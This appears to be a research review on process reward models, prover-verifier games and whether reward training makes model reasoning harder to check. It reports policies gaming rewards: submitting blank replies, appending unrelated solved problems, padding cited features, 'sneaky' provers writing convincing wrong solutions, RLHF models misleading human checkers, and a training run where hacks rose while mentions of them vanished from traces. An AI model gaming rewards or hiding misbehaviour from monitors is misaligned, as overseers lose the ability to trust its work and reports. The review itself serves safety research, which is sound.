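Most of the lead in the mixture's 53.3 average comes from one small benchmark, AMC 2023, where training on the mixture gave 82.5% on 40 problems and training on either of the other two rewards gave 60%. The other four benchmarks averaged 46.0 for the mixture, 45.4 for the PRM and 45.3 for verifiable rewards. For the other two policies, the mixture still leads verifiable rewards by more than three points without AMC 2023, so it probably does help. However, these scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they overstate the final performance of any run that later collapsed. An ablation in the paper also lists the PRM-only scores for Qwen2.5-7B as the mixture's, so one of the two labels must be wrong.

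Policies trained with PRM rewards learned faster, needing about 30% as many updates to reach the same MATH-500 accuracy as policies trained with verifiable rewards.

In Cheng and colleagues' runs, training on the mixture also stayed stable, whereas the policy hacked the PRM when trained on it alone. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* could not reliably reproduce this result. Adding verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems didn't consistently delay hacking, and hacking came earlier in one run with the human-labelled PRM and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

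A tenth may be too little because rewarding right answers with 1 on a tenth of the problems adds at most 0.1 to an honest policy's average reward. A blank line earns 0.65 from the human-labelled PRM on every problem. An honest solution whose lowest step scores below 0.55 therefore earns less on average than a blank line, even if the policy always gets the answer right. The outcome depends on the PRM's score for an empty reply, which differs between the two studies.

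Checking against known answers can also reward bad traces. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward in the mixture, training collapsed at step 365. Shortly before, the policy had begun to write long, repetitive traces that still contained the right answer, and the answer check accepted them. Within five updates the policy was ruined. The team tried giving such traces no reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed.

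A developer can also phase the PRM out instead of adding answers. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained on both process and outcome rewards. When the weight on the process reward was fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before it produced a result, much like the mathematics policy that made plans but never solved the problems. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated this failure.

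### Solving a different problem

A generative verifier is given the finished solution, so it should detect when a policy hasn't solved the problem. Rahman and colleagues trained 14-billion-parameter verifiers to judge each step and then the whole solution, and used the final yes-or-no verdict to reward a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy.

The policy learned to earn high scores without solving the problem it was given. After attempting the problem, it appended an unrelated one that it could already solve. One task was to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The correct answer is 204, but the policy calculated a walking speed of 2.5 kilometres per hour, boxed that as its answer, and then multiplied a small matrix by −½. The verifier gave it a reward of 1. With the two versions of the verifier that judge individual steps, training rewards reached 1 within 50 to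 100 updates, and accuracy on real problems fell to almost zero.

The reward model was at fault here because it judged the wrong problem. A fixed rule outside the model solved this by giving zero to any trace with more than one answer, more than one boxed expression or any text after the answer. With this rule, the policy trained with the verifier that explains its verdict on each step averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, against 43.9% for the policy trained with verifiable rewards. Several of the benchmarks are small, but the gap was still 3.7 points with 16 samples per problem. Random rewards brought no improvement.

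This is the best evidence in these studies that a learned reward can beat one based on known answers in mathematics, but it comes from one policy and a reward that uses only the overall verdict. The verifier checks steps, but the policy receives one number per trace, so it gains nothing by splitting or merging steps. A formula that used the step verdicts scored about three points higher on three of the benchmarks, but without a penalty on the number of steps, it led the policy to write longer and longer traces.

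### When the policy outgrows the reward model

A PRM can also work well at the start of training and fail later. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on household tasks in a text game, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The PRM estimated the chance of success after each action from 10,000 recorded attempts by an earlier version of the agent. After 400 updates, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its process reward kept rising.

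The most likely cause of this is that the agent had started to act in ways that the recorded attempts didn't cover, where the PRM's estimates were too high. The target and the formula don't explain it well, because the chance of success is the right thing to maximise in this game and the agent had improved on the same reward for hundreds of updates.

Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the agent strayed too far, but all of their scores kept rising. Retraining worked better. In the main experiment, each round trained a new PRM on new attempts by the latest agent, and success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then to 85.8% and 88.1%.

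### Training with an exact reward for comparison

In all of these studies, researchers had to infer the quality of the reasoning from final answers or from reading samples. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task outside mathematics in which a computer can score the reasons themselves. A small program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The policy has to state the decision and cite the features behind it. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, software can work out exactly which features settled each decision.

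The true score combines precision and recall. If three features determine a decision and the policy cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it cites eight features including those three, recall is still 1 but precision is 3/8, so the score is 0.55.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on this exact reward and on deliberately flawed ones, for 150 updates each. Before training, the policy had a true score of 0.731 on held-out programs.

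| What the training reward measured | Reported score after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact reward | same as true score | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second and third rewards never penalise unnecessary features, so the policy learned to pad its list with them. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. The explanations did not get unusually long, so a length check would have missed the padding.

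The policy learned almost nothing from the reward for a right decision. It was nearly always right from the start, so in 137 of the 150 updates all the traces in a group scored 1 and every advantage was zero. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute this to the reward and the group comparison together. A different training formula could have extracted more signal, but the signal would hardly have been better, because this reward favored the worse of two explanations half the time.

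Before any training, the team scored prepared explanations of known quality to measure how often each reward preferred the worse of two. The reward that led to the worst padding did so in 21% of pairs. A reward with heavy random noise did so in 31%, but it only weakened learning and caused no padding. A policy can learn to exploit a fault that the reward always overlooks, but random errors have no consistent pattern to exploit. The overlooked padding lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, though by varying amounts.

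## What makes reasoning checkable, and can checkability be rewarded?

One remedy for reward hacking is to look for the scoring model's faults during training and retrain it on any that are found. Prover-verifier games do this by training a model to write wrong solutions that score well. They also aim to make solutions checkable, meaning that a reader with limited ability can reliably tell from a solution whether it is correct, even when its author is trying to mislead.

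### Correct, readable, checkable and faithful

One problem in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The answer is 42 + 126 = 168. A trace in the paper gives yesterday's number as 42, calculates today's as 3 × 42 = 126, and then states the answer as 168.

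The trace is easy to read and its answer is correct, but it never adds 42 to 126. Another trace in the paper, written to mislead, has the same two steps and ends with 126 as the answer. To tell which answer is right, a reader has to go back to the question and do the missing addition, so the correct trace is not very checkable. It also isn't faithful, meaning it doesn't record how the model arrived at the answer. The model was rewriting another model's solution and was instructed to end with that solution's answer.

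A trace can also have some of these properties without the others. For example, a trace that shows the multiplication error behind its answer is faithful and checkable but wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained on partly shuffled traces were almost as accurate as models trained on clean ones, although none of the traces they wrote passed verification. In the user studies of *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated correct traces generated by an algorithm as easier to interpret than raw traces from DeepSeek-R1. But a high rating doesn't show that a reader would have caught a mistake. It can also be hard to tell which steps mattered, even in a readable trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the important steps can be identified from the text fairly well in wrong responses but hardly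 at all in right ones.

A reader can check a solution without knowing how its author found it, as mathematicians do with proofs. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) calls this verifiability without transparency. Checking a solution this way is a narrower goal than understanding the model.

### Completeness and soundness

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) defines checkability by two properties from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a powerful prover. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1.

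- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and v = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem and every prover of the same kind, if the solution is incorrect, v = 0.

A useful verifier accepts correct solutions and is sound, meaning that it rejects wrong ones. It could meet just one of these requirements by accepting everything or rejecting everything. ProcessBench tests for both kinds of mistake, but on a fixed set of solutions. Soundness is harder to achieve because an author trying to mislead the verifier can keep submitting new solutions. If a verifier accepts one wrong solution in 1,000, and an author submits 1,000 independent wrong solutions, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

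No neural network meets either condition perfectly, so the team wanted a verifier that would accept most correct solutions and reject most of the wrong ones that a limited amount of training could find. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so a complete verifier has to accept the library trace even though it is missing an addition.

### The game, round by round

Kirchner and colleagues used problems from GSM8K and about 100,000 synthetic ones, half for training the verifier and half for the prover. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but the main verifier had only about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round went as follows:

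1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. In the opening round, all the solutions come from the untrained prover. Later rounds add solutions from earlier provers.
2. The prover, a single model, learns two roles through reinforcement learning. A prompt tells it to be either helpful or "sneaky". The helpful role earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.
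3. The round ends when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones. These wrong solutions go into the verifier's training data, both models return to their starting weights, and the next round begins.

The reward that worked best compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem and role. The table shows the reward for a solution that scores 0.8 above that average and for any solution that scores below it.

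| Role and answer | 0.8 above average | Below average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, right | +0.8 | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong | −0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky, wrong | +0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky, right | −0.8 | −1 |

A correct but unconvincing answer from the helpful role can therefore receive a lower reward than a wrong one. This breaks a condition of the paper's theorem, which links completeness and soundness to an equilibrium of the game. The theorem also assumes a prover that can produce any solution to any problem, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

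The team also tried a reward that follows the theorem more closely, with a flat penalty whenever the answer didn't suit the role, but it worked less well. With this reward, the two roles kept writing in different styles, and the team suspects that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. With the main reward, a small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last.

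The wrong solutions became subtler over the rounds. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the round 3 solution is all right, so a reader can catch the error only by comparing the solution with the question.

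The verifier became harder to fool. The team tested it by training new sneaky provers against it with three different rewards, and the provers generally needed more training to succeed in later rounds. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three attacks for 8,000 training steps in every round after the first. The game worked badly when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover or the same size. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, and a prover may find it easier to predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

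### What people could check in 45 seconds

To test whether solutions that are easy for a small verifier to check are also easy for people to check, the team hired 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct. Each person saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions and had 45 seconds for each, with no calculator or scratch paper. After the team excluded four people who did no better than chance, 15,983 judgements remained.

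The comparison model was a prover trained only to get the right answer. As training went on, it solved each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. They also took longer to reach a correct verdict. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where they most needed to spot mistakes.

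With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and people judged the two models' solutions about equally well. The game therefore left solutions about as easy to check as they had been at the start.

Some of the difference may come from length alone. A solution that works through a problem three times takes longer to read, and 45 seconds may not be enough. The experiment can't show how people would have done with more time.

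The main study also didn't test soundness, the half of the definition that concerns an author who tries to mislead. Its wrong solutions were mistakes by provers trying to be right. The evidence on soundness comes from an earlier pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit, in which accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round. The team calls the pilot potentially flawed because people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Still, the small verifier became harder to fool, and the pilot gives no sign that people did.

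### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other's at about 80%. According to OpenAI's summary, the game achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone. Together, these figures would put the starting model's accuracy at about 40%.

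Part of the tax may come from how the team ran the game. The helpful and sneaky roles shared the same weights, and the helpful role's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, as the sneaky role learned to give wrong answers. The prover also had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. Work that helps a model find the answer can be useless to a reader, so Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a separate model to turn rough working into a clear solution.

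### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver, Llama-2-7B, only for correctness. They then trained a translator, based on the same model, to rewrite the solver's work for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it is given the true answer and has to argue for a different one. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

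| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. This was almost guaranteed, because the prompt gave the translator the answer and told it to finish with that answer. The comparison with the ordinary game isn't quite fair either, because the prover in that game had no separate space to work out the answer first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the prover's low accuracy.

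There is little evidence on the more important question of whether the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier improved. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people and offer only sample translations, which they describe as generally shorter and more structured in later rounds. The library trace is a sample from round 8. It omits the addition, which the wordy version from round 0 included.

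The system also has trouble with problems the solver gets wrong, which were 43% of the test set. A good translation of a wrong solution would make the mistake easy to find, but in Kim and Lee's game the faithful translator earns more for being convincing whether or not the solver was right. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both roles then try to trick the verifier.

The training reward only partly fixes this. When the solver is wrong, a translation that scores below its group's average loses 2 points, and one that scores above it loses one point for each standard deviation above the average. Each group has four translations, so no score can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. The more convincing translations of a wrong answer are therefore still penalised less.

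### Does a trace help its reader?

Other work since 2024 has measured how much a reasoning trace helps readers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged answers to competition problems, some with the model's reasoning and some without. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. Each figure is based on 152 judgements, so the difference is only four judgements and could easily be chance, but the reasoning didn't help much.

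For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used small language models as readers. They looked at wrong answers that a reader had accepted before seeing the reasoning. On GSM8K, readers caught 71.7% of these after reading the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model. Readers caught 60.2% when the Tulu model had also undergone preference optimisation, which trains a model towards responses that people or other models prefer.

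On GSM8K, rewriting the reasoning in a more structured, professional or simple style made answers harder to judge for all three models tested. Comparing the solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out disagreements helped. This adds information that the original reasoning didn't contain.

Presentation can still affect how well people check reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph of the reasoning and 66.1% of the time with plain text. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding on style rewrites, since an interactive graph changes how a person works through the steps, while the rewrites changed only the text given to a language model.

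Another approach is to test whether a trace helps a weaker model solve the problem. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models the opening parts of traces from 12 open reasoning models and recorded how often they reached the right answer. The most accurate reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, came 11th on this measure, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, came first. On mathematics, small models were also better at judging the correctness of traces from models that did well on this measure. On graduate-level science, that link disappeared after adjustment for length, perhaps because the small models lacked the facts they needed.

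Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, turned a similar test into a reward. They cut each trace at a random point and rewarded the policy if a smaller model could finish it correctly, in addition to the usual reward for a right answer. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the usual reward alone, at 77.0% versus 76.2% on MATH-500 and 92.0% versus 89.4% on GSM8K, so writing for a weaker reader doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The reward encourages useful traces, but it doesn't test whether their reasoning is sound. A trace could earn it by stating the answer early without justification, and nobody in this set-up tries to mislead the smaller model.

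### Fixed rewards and retrained verifiers

Ordinary reward models do little to reward a policy for writing reasoning that a weaker reader can follow. Roytburg and colleagues compared traces on 1,761 problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved. Scores from two outcome reward models and the Qwen PRM had almost no correlation with how much the traces helped small models. This is partly by design, because a perfect error detector gives every error-free trace the same score, however hard it is to follow.

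Training on a fixed reward can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a reward model trained on human judgements scored a policy's answers to questions about long passages, along with its arguments for them. People had three minutes to check each answer. They accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the policy's training and 65.1% afterwards, while its accuracy barely improved. In programming, where the policy was rewarded for passing two simple tests, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

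If the reward model is fixed, an argument that gets a high score for a wrong answer will keep getting it, so training makes such arguments more common. In a prover-verifier game, the verifier trains on that argument labelled as wrong, so the prover has to find something else in the next round. Labelling requires known answers, at least during training, and developers often lack them in the areas where they most need learned rewards.

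Unlike ordinary training, the game also never gives the helpful prover a positive reward for a wrong answer, however convincing. Kirchner and colleagues tested training without this protection by rewarding a prover only for its score and retraining the verifier on the results after each round. The verifier generally became harder to exploit, but people's accuracy in judging the solutions didn't change significantly. That result comes from the same flawed pilot, so it is only weak evidence that retraining the verifier isn't enough by itself.

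Once the game ends, the verifier is a fixed model again, and its record against three kinds of attack doesn't guarantee that it will withstand a different one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model is a reliable checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known upper limit, whatever the prover does. Some tasks provide such a limit. For example, if a timetable has to meet 20 requirements and breaks at least one, checking one requirement at random has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing the problem, however persuasive the author is.

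More checks improve soundness but can reduce completeness, because people make mistakes. Suppose each check catches a false claim at least half the time, and a person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time. If we ignore human mistakes on false claims, five checks let through at most about 3% of them, and ten let through at most 0.1%. But if one failed check is enough to reject a claim, a true claim may survive five checks only 77% of the time and ten checks only 60%.

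## Does training on scores make reasoning harder to check?

Outside prover-verifier games, developers usually train a policy to earn a reward and hope that its traces stay readable. The reward may depend on the final answer alone, on the steps, or on whether a grader accepts the trace. To show that any of these rewards makes reasoning harder to check, researchers must measure how hard it is to check before and after training, and few experiments do.

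### Causal importance and sufficiency

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to make this comparison for final-answer rewards.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the policy's own answer depends on its trace. Take a trace of T tokens that ended in a particular answer. Cut it after token k, make the policy answer at once, and call the probability that it gives the same answer p_k. With p_T for the probability after the full trace,

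CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here, each distribution covers two outcomes, giving that answer or giving any other. The divergence is 0 when p_k and p_T are equal and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms. Suppose p_k is 0.1 for the first half of a trace, 0.5 for the next quarter and 0.9 for the last. The divergences are 0.53, 0.15 and 0, so the CIR is 0.30. If p_k is 0.9 from the first token, the CIR is 0 and the trace makes no difference to the answer.

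A useful trace can have a low CIR. For example, if a policy works out the answer in the first tenth of the trace and uses the rest to check it, the CIR is about 0.05.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader can get the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and have GPT-4o-mini work it out twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A low SR means the trace leaves out information the reader needs. They acknowledge that a high SR is weaker evidence, because a trace can skip necessary steps and still lead to an unambiguous answer.

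SR also differs from checkability because its formula doesn't use the correct answer. For example, a misleading solution from the prover-verifier game puts Shawna's age at 15 and her father's at 75. Without the question, a reader would answer 75. When the same reader has the question, SR is 1 if it misses the error and answers 75 again, and 0 if it notices the error and answers 45.

### What final-answer rewards changed

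The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, and 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems whose answers a program can score. The team chose tasks that the model could sometimes solve, then trained it with reinforcement learning to get the right answer.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. These results support the claim in the paper's title that outcome rewards don't guarantee good traces. They don't show that such rewards generally make traces worse, because each measure held steady or rose on more than half of the tasks.

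The effect of training depended heavily on the kind of task. In geometry, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines crossed, and both measures rose. On a task that applies a list of operations to a matrix, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans that never showed an intermediate matrix. Tasks that started with high values tended to keep them (the rank correlation between initial and final values was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR). Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks.

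Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of the tasks without writing a trace, so they trained it again to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to write traces was 5 points less accurate on average than the one trained to answer immediately. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the model trained to write traces was 18 points more accurate.

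GRPO may explain this, because it reinforces every token in a successful trace, whether or not the token contributed to the answer. When the answer depends on the trace, traces with useful steps succeed more often, so training makes those steps more common. But if the answer doesn't depend on the trace, a vague trace gets the same reward as a detailed one.

Most of the tasks with very low values involved puzzles or algorithms, not ordinary mathematics. For mathematics, the best direct evidence is still OpenAI's human study, in which heavy training for correctness made solutions harder for people to judge. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift: How RLVR Spontaneously Aligns Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on this kind of verifiable reward can make traces more informative to a monitor, even when training doesn't target this.

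### Repairing the traces

Yu and colleagues tried two fixes. For eight tasks with values close to zero, they first fine-tuned the model on worked explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

| Explanations used first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
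| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without explanations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. In the paper's example, the model had previously answered a matrix problem with a vague plan. After 64 explanations, it listed the matrix after every operation. The final matrix printed in the paper has a 5 where the previous step has an 8, a mistake readers can spot only because the trace now shows that step.

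The other repair needs no explanations. The team added SR or CIR to the reward for the right answer, with equal weight:

reward = answer score + SR, or reward = answer score + CIR

To save computation, they calculated CIR at ten points in the trace instead of at every token. Adding either CIR or SR to the reward raised both measures and left accuracy about the same as with the ordinary reward. The rise in SR from CIR training is the more persuasive result, because a policy usually improves on whatever measure it trains on. Training on SR could also have taught the policy to copy the question into its trace, so they measured again after deleting paraphrases of the question and found that the gains remained.

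The SR reward can still favour more convincing wrong solutions over less convincing ones. A wrong answer gets nothing from the answer score, but it gets a full point from SR if the reader misses the error and nothing if the reader catches it with the help of the question. Yu and colleagues didn't test this with an author that tries to mislead.

### Right answers and invalid traces without any reward

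Models trained without reinforcement learning can also give correct answers with invalid traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the study with the shuffled training traces, also trained a model only on valid ones. The model has 124 million parameters and learned from synthetic word problems whose quantities and dependencies are all known, so a program can check every step. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and the test problems had up to 23. Each column of the table covers 4,096 problems.

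| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with invalid traces | 20 | 256 | 750 |
| As a share of correct answers | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Invalid traces with no error in format or arithmetic | 19 | 200 | 384 |

To find the errors in the last row, a reader has to compare the trace with the problem. In the paper's running example, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands still gets the right total, because both numbers are 21.

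Luck explains some of these answers, since all arithmetic is modulo 23 and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. At 23 operations, about 2,470 traces were invalid or ended in a wrong answer, and 750 of them (30%) had the right answer. That is twice the rate from always answering 0, so many of the invalid traces probably still contained useful work.

A final-answer reward would give all 2,376 correct answers in the experiment the same reward, so it would also reinforce the 750 with invalid traces. The experiment can't show how this would change a model. Comparing the share of invalid traces among right answers before and after training could also be misleading. A trained policy solves harder problems, and right answers to harder problems more often have invalid traces, so the share could rise even if the traces for each problem were as good as before.

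### Step rewards calculated from known solutions

Rewarding the steps should help with this, and one small comparison tests whether it does. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with different mixtures of process and outcome rewards. They checked the steps with a program rather than a learned PRM. The program took the intermediate calculations from GSM8K's reference solutions and marked a step correct if its result matched the expected one. The process reward was the share of correct steps, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

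The table's accuracy column covers all 1,319 test questions. The other columns cover 45 questions, balanced by difficulty. A valid trace has no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps. The length column gives the difference in steps between the trace and the reference solution.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Length difference | Matching steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
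| Process only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |

Training on process rewards alone produced the most accurate model but the fewest valid traces. According to the paper's abstract, this model has more valid steps and a length closer to the reference, but the paper's table shows the opposite on both counts. GPT-4o classified the errors and often found contradictions in the long traces. The mixture produced the most valid traces, although its lead over the untrained model was two questions (0.60 against 0.56).

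The reward formula may explain the extra length. A trace with three correct steps out of four scores 0.75, and adding two easy steps that match the reference raises this to five out of six, or 0.83. The length penalty doesn't apply until a trace passes 1.5 times the reference length, so a four-step problem allows two extra steps without penalty. Palandye and colleagues found that these traces sometimes repeated steps.

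The fall in the share of matching steps from 0.79 to 0.64 is harder to explain, because the model was trained on almost exactly that quantity. Each condition had only one training run, and the paper doesn't specify who or what judged validity. The untrained model answered without reasoning in the test that measured its accuracy, so it is unclear how its traces compare with the others. The results are a reason to test accuracy and validity separately, but they are too weak to show that process rewards damage traces or that a mixture repairs them.

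### Learned rewards for reasoning

A learned PRM could make reasoning easier or harder to check. It could make checking easier because its training labels penalise false steps and may also penalise steps that a labeller couldn't follow. But a PRM that gives low scores to false starts discourages the policy from writing them down. The policy might stop making them, or it might keep exploring without leaving a record, which would produce a tidier trace with less information about how the policy reached the answer.

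Cheng et al., Ding et al., Rahman et al. and Tiwari et al. all trained policies on PRM or verifier scores and tracked rewards, accuracy and samples of the output. None of them measured whether people or other models became worse at catching the policy's errors, so for step-scoring models in mathematics, the claim that training on scores makes reasoning harder to check is an inference.

There is some evidence that training on scores makes reasoning harder to check. PRM training can produce empty replies and gains that depend on wording, and PRM scores have almost no correlation with how much a trace helps a small model. These results show that a trace can score high without being easy to check, but not that traces become harder to check as their scores rise. A policy could learn wording that the PRM scores higher while readers still find the errors in its solutions as easily as before.

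Wen, Zhong and colleagues found direct evidence with a different kind of learned reward. People accepted far more wrong answers after the policy had trained on a reward model of human judgements. That part of the study did not involve step scores or mathematics. The effect can therefore occur when a learned reward stands in for a reader with limited time, but its size may be quite different for a PRM trained on careful step labels.

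*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a design that could fill the gap. It tests three models on twelve tasks before and after training, with three fixed language models as monitors. During reinforcement learning, a fourth model judges the traces. However, this training is meant to make traces more informative to monitors, so the experiment tests a remedy rather than the effect of training with an ordinary PRM.

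The missing experiment is to train the same policy twice, once on final answers and once with a PRM added, then ask readers to find the first error in wrong solutions to the same problems. Readers should also see solutions from the policy before training, with all solutions unlabeled and in random order. Since a PRM might change how many problems the policy gets wrong, the comparison should use problems that all three versions fail to solve. Comparing solutions of similar length would help separate the effect of unclear reasoning from that of longer reading time.

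### Rewarding traces that look acceptable

The clearest risk comes from a reward that penalises a reasoning trace for containing plans to misbehave. A policy trained on this reward can learn to leave those plans out of the trace and still misbehave.

Google measured this in a small training run that was not part of any released model. According to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% during training, while words about hacking in the traces fell by 61%. The share of cases in which the trace didn't mention the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the traces, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

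If the 26% rise means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 by the end. The number that appeared in the traces would fall from 89 to 80, while the number that did not would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the hacks in the traces would conclude that hacking had fallen by a tenth.

Developers have also graded traces by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case at OpenAI, where graders had access to the traces of several released models during part of their training. According to the review, Anthropic had also exposed traces in 8% of the training episodes of three of its models.

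OpenAI found that access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. It also measured monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect a property such as misbehaviour from what a model writes or does, and found that it stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect. Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely, but points out that the loss of something rare might not show up in an average.

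In Redwood's example, a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the traces that the affected grader scored, and the grader marks down only those traces. The grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's traces, so this would affect 15 traces in a million. (The figure printed in the review is ten times as high.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing anything else in its traces, which would leave the average monitorability score the same. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that training suppressed mentions of this kind.

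OpenAI also ran experiments to see how much pressure it takes to change a trace. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood finds this evidence persuasive for the properties that OpenAI tested, such as how confident a trace sounds, but a rare admission might disappear faster. The total amount of training is also large enough that even a weak effect on the grader could matter.

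A reward based on the trace doesn't have to encourage concealment. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward traces that have high mutual information with the model's output, meaning that knowing the trace should make the output much easier to predict. The reward needs neither labels nor a monitor, so the model has no monitor to learn to fool. It improved monitorability in three models that had lost some of it, including one trained against a monitor. Like CIR, this reward strengthens the link between the trace and the output, but a trace with that link can still contain a mistake that a reader would miss.

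### What changed in frontier models

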